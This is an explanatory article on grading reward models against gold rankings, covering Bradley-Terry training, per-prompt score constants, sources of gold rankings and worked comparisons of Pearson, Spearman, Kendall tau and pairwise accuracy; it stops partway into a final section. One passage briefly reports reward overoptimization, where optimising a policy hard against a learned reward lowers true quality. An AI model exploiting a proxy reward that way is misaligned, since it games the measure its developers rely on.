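# Comparing reward models with gold rankings: Pearson, Spearman, Kendall tau-b and mean reciprocal rank

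## Reward models, gold rankings and prompts with several responses

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score, higher for better responses. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judges, who are slow and expensive. They use them to pick the best of several responses and as the training signal for the language model.

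A bad reward model does damage in both roles, so people test reward models before relying on them. The common test uses pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and counts how often the reward model gives that one the higher score. Richer test sets have several responses to each prompt, with trusted scores or a trusted ordering, called the gold scores or gold ranking. A test prompt with three or more such responses is a multi-response prompt. Grading a reward model on one means comparing its ordering of the responses with the gold ordering. The most common measures for this are Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, Kendall's tau-b and mean reciprocal rank, and they can give different results about which of two reward models is better.

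### Training on preference pairs

Most reward models are built from language models. A language model's final layer turns its internal state into probabilities for the next word. Developers replace that layer with a small linear layer that has a single output, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The modified network takes the prompt x and the response y and returns a score r(x, y).

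In the standard method nobody tells the network what the score ought to be. The training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, plus a record of which one a judge preferred. Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength p(i) and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives

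P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training then adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it compactly: this is logistic regression on reward differences.

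Ranking several responses to a prompt produces many pairs at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Training on all of a prompt's pairs together prevented this overfitting.

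Developers can also fit a reward model's score directly to human ratings, or prompt a general language model with no special training to judge responses against written criteria. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls these prompted judges generative reward models. If such a judge returns a number, the same ranking measures apply to it.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The language model that writes the responses goes by the name of the policy. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is: it draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write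 the usual objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on responses somewhat like those it was trained on.

Optimising too hard against an imperfect score lowers true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that gold scores rose and then fell as optimisation against a learned reward model continued. Best-of-n optimises fairly gently, since its divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 at n = 16 and only about 10 at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs more divergence for the same improvement.

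### A free constant for every prompt

Only the difference between two scores enters the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a reward model gives two responses 3 and 1. Another model gives them 103 and 101. Both imply the same 88% preference, so no amount of preference data can favour one model over the other. In general, let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt alone. Then

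r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

for every pair of responses to x, and the loss stays exactly the same. The constant c(x) can differ from prompt to prompt in any way whatever.

Adding c(x) to the reward affects neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, it shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, so the winner stays the same. For reinforcement learning, Rafailov and colleagues show that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response its starting probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a normalising sum over all responses to x. Adding c(x) multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels.

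The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes the long-known result that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so no data can identify that constant. For a fixed set of items, the comparisons must connect all the items to one another for this constant to be the only thing left undetermined, a classical condition given in *ResponseRank* (2025). Preference data for reward models fail this condition because each pair compares responses to the same prompt. The responses therefore form a separate group for each prompt, and each group has its own undetermined constant. A neural network still outputs some overall level of scores for each prompt. These levels aren't random, because the network shares its weights across prompts, but they depend on how it generalises, and no comparison in the data checks them.

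Developers do choose a zero point for a reward model's scores. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero, and Gao and colleagues shifted theirs so that the starting policy's responses averaged zero. Each shift adds the same constant to every score, so the differences between prompts' score levels stay the same.

If a poem scores 4.1 and an answer to a tax question scores 2.3, pairwise training doesn't justify calling the poem the better response. If both were answers to the tax question, the same gap would mean an 86% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one. This is the reason to grade a reward model prompt by prompt and to be suspicious of a pooled correlation, which is computed over the responses to all prompts together.

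The levels can still be informative in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied data selection, where responses to different prompts compete on score. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses that scored highest overall. Then they repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the reward model's average on separate reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction cannot change the order of responses within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six reward models in the core analysis, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The drop was largest for a model trained on pairwise preferences. The raw levels evidently held some information about which prompts had good responses.

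On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that 34 to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores was between prompts, while the human ratings varied almost not at all between prompts. The pairwise loss does not penalise this mismatch, although training on absolute ratings would.

### Where the gold ranking comes from

Every source of gold rankings has its own kinds of error, so a reward model can score lower for ranking responses correctly where the gold ranking is wrong.

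Human rankings are the obvious source, but people disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a separate group of labellers on about 77%. A reward model that matched one labeller perfectly would therefore still differ from another on roughly a quarter of pairs. These labellers also hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Votes from actual users avoid this guessing, but they tend to come one pair at a time. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 human preferences from the public voting site Chatbot Arena. Each compares just two responses, which is too few for a ranking.

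Averaging over more people removes random disagreement but not shared bias. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses judges who fall back on defaults when they are short of attention, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley-Terry scores fit a consistent default well, so the data look normal, but the default can still reverse the order the same judges would have reached on reflection. Preferences may also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, in which case no ranking can match them all.

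Researchers who need gold scores in bulk often use a second, usually larger, reward model in place of human raters. Gao and colleagues did this because human labels cost too much for their purpose. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold scores, and trained models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its choices. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. In some runs they added random errors to the labels, following the Bradley-Terry formula, to make them more like human data. Because a gold model can score any response on demand, this method is well suited to studying how optimisation behaves. But a high grade shows only that the tested model agrees with the gold model, including where the gold model is wrong.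 And if the gold model was trained on pairs, its scores too have an arbitrary constant added for each prompt.

A prompted language model can fill the same role. For *RMB*, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 score each response on a five-point scale. On 200 sampled pairs, GPT-4's order agreed with that of human annotators for 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs, about as often as two InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other.

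Checklists break the judgement of a response into smaller judgements. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) splits each of 842 instructions into separate requirements, a little over five on average, and records which of them each response meets. It counts one response as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. Ranking responses by the share of requirements met would treat every requirement as equally important, and would put a response that meets three minor requirements above one that meets the two that matter. Annotators then removed doubtful comparisons, such as those where both responses broke a rule but the worse-ranked one broke it less badly, and kept about 71%. The resulting rankings are cleaner but incomplete. An instruction has about seven responses, which make about 21 possible pairs, and only about 11 of those pairs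 have a gold order.

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt on mathematics, coding and similar benchmarks and marked each one right or wrong with the benchmark's own checker. The resulting gold ranking doesn't depend on taste, but it has only two levels, so an elegant proof and a clumsy one rank equally. On multiple-choice questions, a model can also choose the correct letter by luck after nonsensical reasoning, which is partly why Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. Checkers can also fail because extracting the final answer from a text automatically is unreliable, so Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) verified every mathematics item in *RewardBench 2* by hand.

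### The same coefficients at two levels

Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients appear in two different places in work on reward models, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

When a reward model is graded on a prompt with several responses, each response is a data point with two numbers, the reward model's score and the gold score. The correlation coefficient measures how strongly the two scores are related across the five, ten or 32 responses to that prompt.

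When researchers test a benchmark, each data point is a whole reward model, with one number for its benchmark result and another for its success in actual use. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and the quality of the responses they picked in best-of-n sampling. This result supports the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how closely any one of the models matched a gold ranking. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) includes both levels in a single table, with a row for Kendall's tau over responses and a column for Spearman's coefficient over reward models. Readers can usually tell the two levels apart by checking whether a data point is a response or a reward model.

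### A running example

In this example, one prompt has five responses, A to E, with gold scores of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 2. Five invented reward models, T, L, R, P and Q, rank the responses as follows, where 1 is the best. The score each model gives a response, shown in brackets, is 6 minus the response's rank.

| Response | Gold score | T | L | R | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 (4) | 1 (5) | 1 (5) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) |
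| B | 7 | 1 (5) | 2 (4) | 5 (1) | 1 (5) | 2 (4) |
| C | 6 | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 4 (2) | 2 (4) | 1 (5) |
| D | 5 | 4 (2) | 5 (1) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 5 (1) |
| E | 2 | 5 (1) | 4 (2) | 2 (4) | 5 (1) | 4 (2) |

T swaps the top two responses, and L swaps the bottom two. R ranks the best response first and the other four in reverse order. P ranks the best response fourth and keeps the rest in gold order. Q reverses the top three and swaps the bottom two. None of the rankings has ties. The gold scores are three points apart at either end and one point apart in the middle, whereas every reward model spaces its scores one point apart.

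## Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely the reward model's scores and the gold scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so only the order of the responses counts. Both range from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better agreement. The two are often similar, but they can differ widely when the scores are unevenly spaced.

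### Pearson's r

Take one prompt with n responses. Let xᵢ be the gold score of response i and yᵢ the reward model's score for it, and let x̄ and ȳ be the two averages over the prompt's responses. The covariance is the average of the products (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ). It is positive when responses with above-average gold scores tend to get above-average scores from the reward model. Its size depends on the units of both scales, so Pearson's coefficient r divides it by the two standard deviations:

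r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The averaging over n cancels, so n doesn't appear. For model T in the running example, the gold scores average 6 and T's scores average 3.

| Response | Gold score minus 6 | T's score minus 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| E | −4 | −2 | 8 |

The products add up to 15. The squared deviations add up to 34 for the gold scores and 10 for T, so r = 15/√340, or about 0.81.

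Karl Pearson used this formula in *Mathematical Contributions to the Theory of Evolution* (1896) to study how strongly traits such as height run in families. He found a correlation of about 0.40 between the heights of fathers and sons. He compared the sum of products to the "product-moment" of dynamics, and textbooks still call r the product-moment correlation. Pearson credited the formula to Auguste Bravais, who had published it fifty years earlier, but added an argument that it was the best choice when both quantities follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, because this value of r then makes the observed data most probable. The scores of five responses to a prompt may be far from normally distributed, especially if one response is gibberish. In that case r can still be calculated, but Pearson's argument that the formula is the best choice doesn't apply.

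A model that ranked all five responses correctly with evenly spaced scores would have a Pearson correlation of 18/√340, or 0.98, which is below 1 because the gold scores are unevenly spaced. Swapping the scores of two responses changes the sum of products by the gap between their gold scores times the gap between their reward model scores. T swaps A and B, which are three gold points apart, and this lowers its correlation by a further 3/√340, or 0.16. B and C are only one gold point apart, so a model that swapped only those two would still get 0.92.

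### Shifting, stretching and bending the scale

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt shifts their mean by the same amount, so each score's deviation from the mean stays the same, and r does not change. Preference data leave such a constant undetermined for each prompt, but it has no effect on a Pearson correlation computed separately for each prompt.

Multiplying the scores by a positive number also leaves r unchanged, because the covariance and the standard deviation change by the same factor. (A negative number flips the sign of r.) But preference data do determine the scale of the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, T's one-point lead for B over A means a 73% chance that a judge prefers B. If all of T's scores were ten times larger, that chance would be nearly 100%. T's r would be 0.81 either way, so a high r is no evidence that the implied probabilities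 are right.

Rescaling the scores nonlinearly changes r, even if the order of the responses stays the same. Suppose a reward model ranks the five responses perfectly and gives them scores of 9.2, 6.9, 4.6, 2.3 and 0. These are evenly spaced, so r is 0.98. The corresponding Bradley-Terry strengths, the exponentials of these scores, are roughly 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. If the developer reported these strengths instead, r would fall to 0.80. The model would still predict the same probability for every pair of responses, but its r would be slightly lower than that of T, which puts the wrong response first.

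### Spearman's coefficient

Spearman's ρ avoids this problem by replacing each score with its rank before computing Pearson's r. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the ranks the same, so a model that orders the responses exactly as the gold ranking does has a ρ of 1, however its scores are spaced. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can account for an individual user's needs, defines ρ as the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations.

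The Spearman coefficient is named after the psychologist Charles Spearman. He published *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things* in 1904, while he was still a graduate student, according to PMC Lab's short account of his career.

When there are no ties, the formula simplifies, because both lists contain the same numbers, 1 to n. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two ranks of response i, each measured from the average rank (n + 1)/2. The squares of the aᵢ and the squares of the bᵢ then have the same sum:

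S = n(n² − 1)/12.

Pearson's formula therefore reduces to ρ = Σaᵢbᵢ/S. Let dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ be the difference between the response's two ranks. Squaring and adding up gives

Σdᵢ² = Σaᵢ² + Σbᵢ² − 2Σaᵢbᵢ = 2S − 2Σaᵢbᵢ.

Solving for Σaᵢbᵢ and dividing by S gives ρ = 1 − Σdᵢ²/(2S), or

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

With five responses, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120. T swaps A and B, so each is one place out and the rest are correct. The squared differences sum to 1 + 1 = 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. P ranks A fourth, three places too low, and B, C and D each one place too high. Its squared differences sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. Q ranks A and C two places out, and D and E one place out. Its squared differences sum to 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

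| Model | Sum of squared rank differences | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| L | 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| R | 20 | 0 | 0.11 |
| P | 12 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Q | 10 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

R scores zero because its correct placement of A and its reversal of the other four cancel out. Random orderings also average zero, so the score could make R's ordering look random even though it is far from random.

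The shortcut fails when responses are tied. Tied responses usually share the average of the ranks they occupy, so the two lists of ranks may have different spreads. The online encyclopedia MathWorld notes that Spearman's coefficient is still defined as Pearson's r on the ranks.

### One large error or several small ones

The total number of places by which responses differ from their gold positions is 6 for both P and Q. But ρ is lower for P because it uses squared displacements, so a displacement of three places counts nine times as much as a displacement of one.

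If a model moves one response k places and keeps the rest in order, k other responses each shift by one place, so the squared rank differences sum to k² + k. That is 2 for a move of one place, 6 for two, 12 for three and 20 for four. With six responses, a model that puts the best response fourth and keeps the rest in order gets a ρ of 0.66. A model that swaps first with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth gets 0.83, although the total displacement is six places in both cases.

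The rank differences are squared because Spearman's coefficient applies Pearson's formula to ranks, not because anyone wanted to penalise large errors. Other rank measures don't square them. For example, the "footrule" that Spearman proposed in 1906 uses the absolute rank differences and would give P and Q the same score. The bibliography of Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* records that Pearson criticised the method in 1907 and offered an improved formula, and that Spearman replied in 1910.

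Whether the heavier penalty is appropriate depends on the use. Putting the best response fourth seems worse than swapping a few neighbours. But ρ penalises a model just as much for putting the worst response three places too high, which may never matter to someone who only wants the best one.

### Curved scorers and extreme responses

In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) used invented data to compare Pearson, Spearman and Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs are in the right order. They studied the automatic scoring of translations, where researchers compare a program's scores with human ones much as they do for reward models. One invented scorer is noisy, with many small ordering errors, but its scores follow a straight line overall. Another puts everything in the right order but has a curved scale. Pearson is much higher than Kendall's tau for the noisy scorer and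 much lower for the curved one. Spearman behaves like Pearson on the noisy scorer and like Kendall's tau on the curved one. They recommend reporting both Pearson and Kendall when a straight-line relationship and the correct order both matter.

They also show the effect of a single extreme point. Adding one item that scores 100 on both scales to the noisy scorer's data gives a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Kendall's tau of 0.82.

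The same thing can happen with the running example. Suppose we add a gibberish sixth response, F. Its gold score is −24 and Q gives it −27, so on both scales it is 30 points below the average of the other five. Q's sum of products rises from 7 to 757, and its Pearson correlation from 0.38 to 0.98. Q is no better than before at ranking the other five responses, and it still puts C first. Its ρ rises only from 0.5 to 0.71, because F can rank no lower than sixth, however low its scores are.

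A model that ranked the five real answers in exactly reverse order, with evenly spaced scores, would have a Pearson correlation of 0.95 if it also gave F a score of −27, but its Spearman ρ would be −0.14.

An extreme score from the reward model alone has the opposite effect. A model that scores the five responses 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 puts them in the correct order and has a Pearson correlation of 0.98. If its score for C jumped from 3 to 1,000, the correlation would fall to almost exactly zero, because C's gold score is average and the other four responses would barely affect the result. Its ρ would fall from 1 to 0.7. A gold standard with a fixed range, such as GPT-4's five-point scale in *RMB*, limits how extreme a gold score can be, but the output of a typical reward model has no fixed range.

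Comparing the two coefficients can help locate a model's errors. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using language models to estimate people's ratings of words, recommends computing both, because Pearson gives more weight to the high and low ends of the scale and Spearman to possibly small differences in the crowded middle. A higher Pearson therefore suggests that agreement comes mostly from the extremes, while a higher Spearman suggests agreement in the middle with some disagreement at the extremes. T fits the second description, with a Spearman of 0.9, a Pearson of 0.81 and an error at the top. But a nonlinear scale also lowers Pearson, and the model with a perfect ranking still had a gap of 0.20 between its coefficients. Distinguishing these cases requires more than the two coefficients, such as a scatter plot of the scores.

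### Whether to trust the gold gaps

The choice between Pearson and Spearman depends largely on whether the sizes of the gaps between gold scores are meaningful. If A really is three times as far above B as B is above C, Spearman loses that information because it uses only ranks. Pearson depends partly on the gap sizes, even when they are an artifact of how someone collected the scores.

A human ranking gives the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between them. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues used both coefficients to grade reward models on five responses per prompt, and marked Pearson as one of the measures that need an absolute score for each response, which may not be available in practice. Numbering the ranked responses 5 to 1 would allow Pearson to be computed, but it assumes that the gaps are equal.

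The best argument for using gold scores, when they are available, is that some differences are too small to matter. Suppose the gold scores of B and C were 6.55 and 6.45, so close that a different judge might well have put C ahead. A model that swapped them and got everything else right would lose about 0.005 in Pearson but 0.1 in Spearman, the same as for swapping A and B. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), which covers the automatic scoring of generated text, criticises both Spearman and Kendall's tau because many of the systems being compared have nearly equal scores, and the rank measures harshly penalise a different order.

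Some evidence also suggests that the gaps in human ratings are informative. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared 32 automatic evaluators with 30 sets of human ratings of summaries, translations, stories and other texts. They tested how well each coefficient distinguished between two evaluators, using the average p-value over all pairs. They also split the texts randomly in half 1,000 times and checked whether each coefficient ranked the evaluators in the same order on both halves. Pearson did best overall on both tests, followed by Spearman and then Kendall's tau. If the gaps were only noise, one would expect Pearson to be less stable than Spearman.

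This result is weaker than it looks because a coefficient can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. If a few terrible texts dominate Pearson in both halves of the data, the evaluators that spot terrible texts will rank highest both times. The data were also human ratings on numerical scales, so the result provides little evidence about gold scores from another reward model.

When the scores come from another reward model based on the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses measures how consistently people choose one over the other, which may have little to do with how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously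 wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the better response in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model assigns them about the same gap. Most datasets have only one comparison for each pair, so the model has to estimate even this consistency from other pairs.

Ordinary rating scales don't measure how much better one response is than another, according to Whitfill and Slocum, because a response rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times worse than one rated 5. They asked people to put a price on the improvement from one response to the other. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, without actually paying. Pricing a pair took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better response. A model trained on the prices predicted prices for new pairs with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, so the prices weren't just noise. This supports the idea that gaps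 in quality are real and that people can report them, but it also gives reason to distrust the gaps in most existing gold scores, which come from choices or ratings.

One of their examples has a very large gap between its two responses, 6.34. The prompt asks for common data structures, and the worse response is only a spreadsheet error message. Another example, with a gap of 0.13, has two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one a little more formal. If gold scores had gaps like these, a model's Pearson correlation would depend mostly on whether it rejected the error message. That would be useful to a developer who wants to filter out broken responses, but someone choosing among 32 decent answers from a good language model would learn very little from it.

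Whitfill and Slocum mainly care about trade-offs between prompts, such as fixing a medical error in one answer while making the style of another worse. Pearson's r would not address this part of their concern even with perfect gold scores. It divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's gold scores, so gaps between answers count only relative to other gaps within the same prompt, and how much is at stake is lost. If the gold scores in the running example were 6.04, 6.01, 6.00, 5.99 and 5.96 instead of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 2, T would still get 0.81.

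## Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking, for each pair of responses, whether the reward model and the gold standard put them in the same order. Maurice Kendall proposed the coefficient in *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938) and described it as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. When there are no ties, tau is a rescaled version of pairwise accuracy, the most common metric for reward models.

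### Counting pairs

A pair of responses is concordant if the reward model and the gold standard put them in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. A prompt with n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If N₊ of them are concordant and N₋ are discordant, then

τ = (N₊ − N₋) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Its average over all possible orderings is zero. The five responses in the running example make ten pairs, and model P's results on them are as follows.

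| Pair | Gold scores | P's scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10, 7 | 2, 5 | discordant |
| A, C | 10, 6 | 2, 4 | discordant |
| A, D | 10, 5 | 2, 3 | discordant |
| A, E | 10, 2 | 2, 1 | concordant |
| B, C | 7, 6 | 5, 4 | concordant |
| B, D | 7, 5 | 5, 3 | concordant |
| B, E | 7, 2 | 5, 1 | concordant |
| C, D | 6, 5 | 4, 3 | concordant |
| C, E | 6, 2 | 4, 1 | concordant |
| D, E | 5, 2 | 3, 1 | concordant |

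Seven pairs are concordant and three are discordant, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Model Q reverses the top three responses, which makes A–B, A–C and B–C discordant, and also swaps D and E. Six pairs are therefore concordant and four are discordant, so τ = 0.2.

The number of discordant pairs is also the minimum number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. P's order is B, C, D, A, E. Swapping A with D, then with C, then with B restores the gold order in three steps. Q's order, C, B, A, E, D, takes four. The two numbers always match because swapping two neighbours changes only their relative order, so each swap removes at most one discordant pair. If a ranking differs from the gold order, at least one pair of neighbours is in the wrong order, and swapping them removes a discordant pair. With five responses, each swap needed lowers tau by 0.2.

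Tau on a single prompt is very noisy. Kendall worked out its distribution over all possible rankings, which shows how often guessing gives a good result. Of the 120 ways to order five responses, 29 have at most three discordant pairs, so a reward model that guessed would do at least as well as P about 24% of the time. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives the variance of tau for random orderings of n responses as 2(2n + 5)/[9n(n − 1)]. For five responses the variance is 1/6, so the standard deviation is 0.41. Averaging over 100 such prompts would reduce it to 0.04.

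### The identity with pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the gold ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for each prompt and then averages over prompts.

Let N = n(n − 1)/2 be the number of pairs for a prompt. Without ties every pair is either concordant or discordant, so N₋ = N − N₊. Substituting this into the formula for tau gives

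τ = [N₊ − (N − N₊)]/N = 2N₊/N − 1 = 2 × accuracy − 1.

| Model | Discordant pairs | Accuracy | Tau | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| L | 1 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R | 6 | 40% | −0.2 | 0 |
| P | 3 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Q | 4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If every prompt has the same number of responses and there are no ties, the same equation holds for averages. Average tau is then twice the average accuracy minus one, so both metrics rank any set of reward models in the same order, and reporting both is redundant. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports both for two benchmarks with four responses per prompt, where the second metric adds information only if there are ties.

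Choosing between them is therefore mostly a matter of presentation. Deutsch and colleagues prefer accuracy because people can read it as the proportion of pairs in the right order, while a tau of 0.4 is harder to interpret. An advantage of tau is that guessing scores zero, as it does for Pearson and Spearman. Differences also look twice as large in tau, so a gain of five percentage points in accuracy is a gain of 0.1 in tau.

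### Ties and unequal numbers of responses

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so N₊ and N₋ no longer add up to N. Suppose model T gave A and B the same score instead of reversing them. It would have nine concordant pairs and no discordant ones, and the formula above would give 0.9. But its accuracy would still be 90%, which corresponds to a tau of 0.8.

Giving half credit for ties restores the identity tau = 2 × accuracy − 1. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge research ideas, gives half credit when it grades models on all six pairs from a ranking of four ideas. With t tied pairs, accuracy becomes (N₊ + t/2)/N. Doubling it and subtracting one gives (2N₊ + t − N)/N, and because N = N₊ + N₋ + t, this equals (N₊ − N₋)/N, which is tau. T's accuracy would be 95% and its tau 0.9. The identity still fails for tau-b, the usual version of tau for data with ties, because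 tau-b has a different denominator.

How much this matters depends on the reward model. One that outputs a decimal number rarely gives two responses the same score, but a language model prompted to rate responses on a coarse scale often does. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports ties in 67% of pairs. With that many ties, accuracy and tau can differ widely.

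When prompts have different numbers of responses, the identity still holds on each prompt, and also for the averages if both are per-prompt averages. But many benchmarks pool the pairs from all prompts and report the share that the reward model gets right. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building and testing Chinese reward models, computes accuracy this way. A prompt with nine responses then contributes 36 pairs, six times as many as a prompt with four.

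This can reverse the order of two reward models. For example, a test might have one prompt with 6 pairs and one with 36. The first reward model gets all 6 pairs right on the small prompt and 24 of 36 on the large one. Its tau values are 1 and 0.33, which average 0.67, and its pooled accuracy is 30/42, or 71%. The second gets 3 of 6 and 33 of 36, so its average tau is lower, at 0.42, but its pooled accuracy is higher, at 86%. If every prompt had the same number of responses, pooling the pairs would give the same accuracy as averaging over prompts.

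The same imbalance occurs in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that prompts with more responses would dominate the loss because they produce more pairs, so developers usually average the loss over each prompt's pairs.

### Gaps and positions

Tau gives every discordant pair the same weight. A model that swapped B and C instead of A and B would have the same tau as T, 0.8, although its Pearson correlation would be higher.

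Tau also does not depend on how many places apart the two responses in a pair are in the gold ranking. Spearman does, which is why the two coefficients disagree about P and Q. Spearman's sum of squared rank differences is exactly twice a weighted count of discordant pairs, where each pair's weight is the number of places apart its responses are in the gold ranking. P's three discordant pairs are one, two and three places apart, so the weighted count is 6 and the sum of squared rank differences is 12. Q's four discordant pairs are one, two, one and one places apart, which gives 5 and 10. Spearman therefore puts Q ahead of P because Q's discordant pairs are closer together, while tau puts Q behind because it has more of them.

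To see why this works in general, take a response with gold rank i and reward model rank m. Suppose a of the responses that should be above it are below it, and b of those that should be below it are above it. Then m = i − a + b. In the weighted count, the response adds i for each of the a pairs and subtracts i for each of the b pairs, so it contributes i(a − b) = i(i − m). The contributions of all the responses sum to Σi² − Σim. Without ties, Σm² equals Σi², so this sum is half of Σ(i − m)².

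Tau still penalises large errors to some extent, because a reward model can't reverse two distant responses without reversing other pairs as well. If it swapped A and E and left the rest alone, each would also be on the wrong side of B, C and D, giving seven discordant pairs and a tau of −0.4.

Tau does not depend on where in the ranking an error occurs. T and L both have one discordant pair and a tau of 0.8, but T's is at the top and L's is at the bottom. In best-of-n sampling with these five responses, L would still pick A, the best response, while T would pick B, which scores three points lower. R would also pick A, despite having a tau of −0.2. Some variants of tau give more weight to the top of the ranking.

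The gaps between the reward model's own scores don't affect tau either. A model could score five responses 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, or 5.00, 4.99, 4.98, 4.97 and 4.96, and tau would be the same. This can matter for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to generate, training is slow, even if every pair is in the right order. A much less accurate reward model that separates the responses better can improve the policy faster. Pearson wouldn't reveal this problem on a single prompt either, because it ignores the scale of the scores.

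### One pair or a full ranking

The common test format of one chosen and one rejected response per prompt comes from the training data. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains that people who label preferences usually see only two responses at a time. The Bradley-Terry loss also works on pairs.

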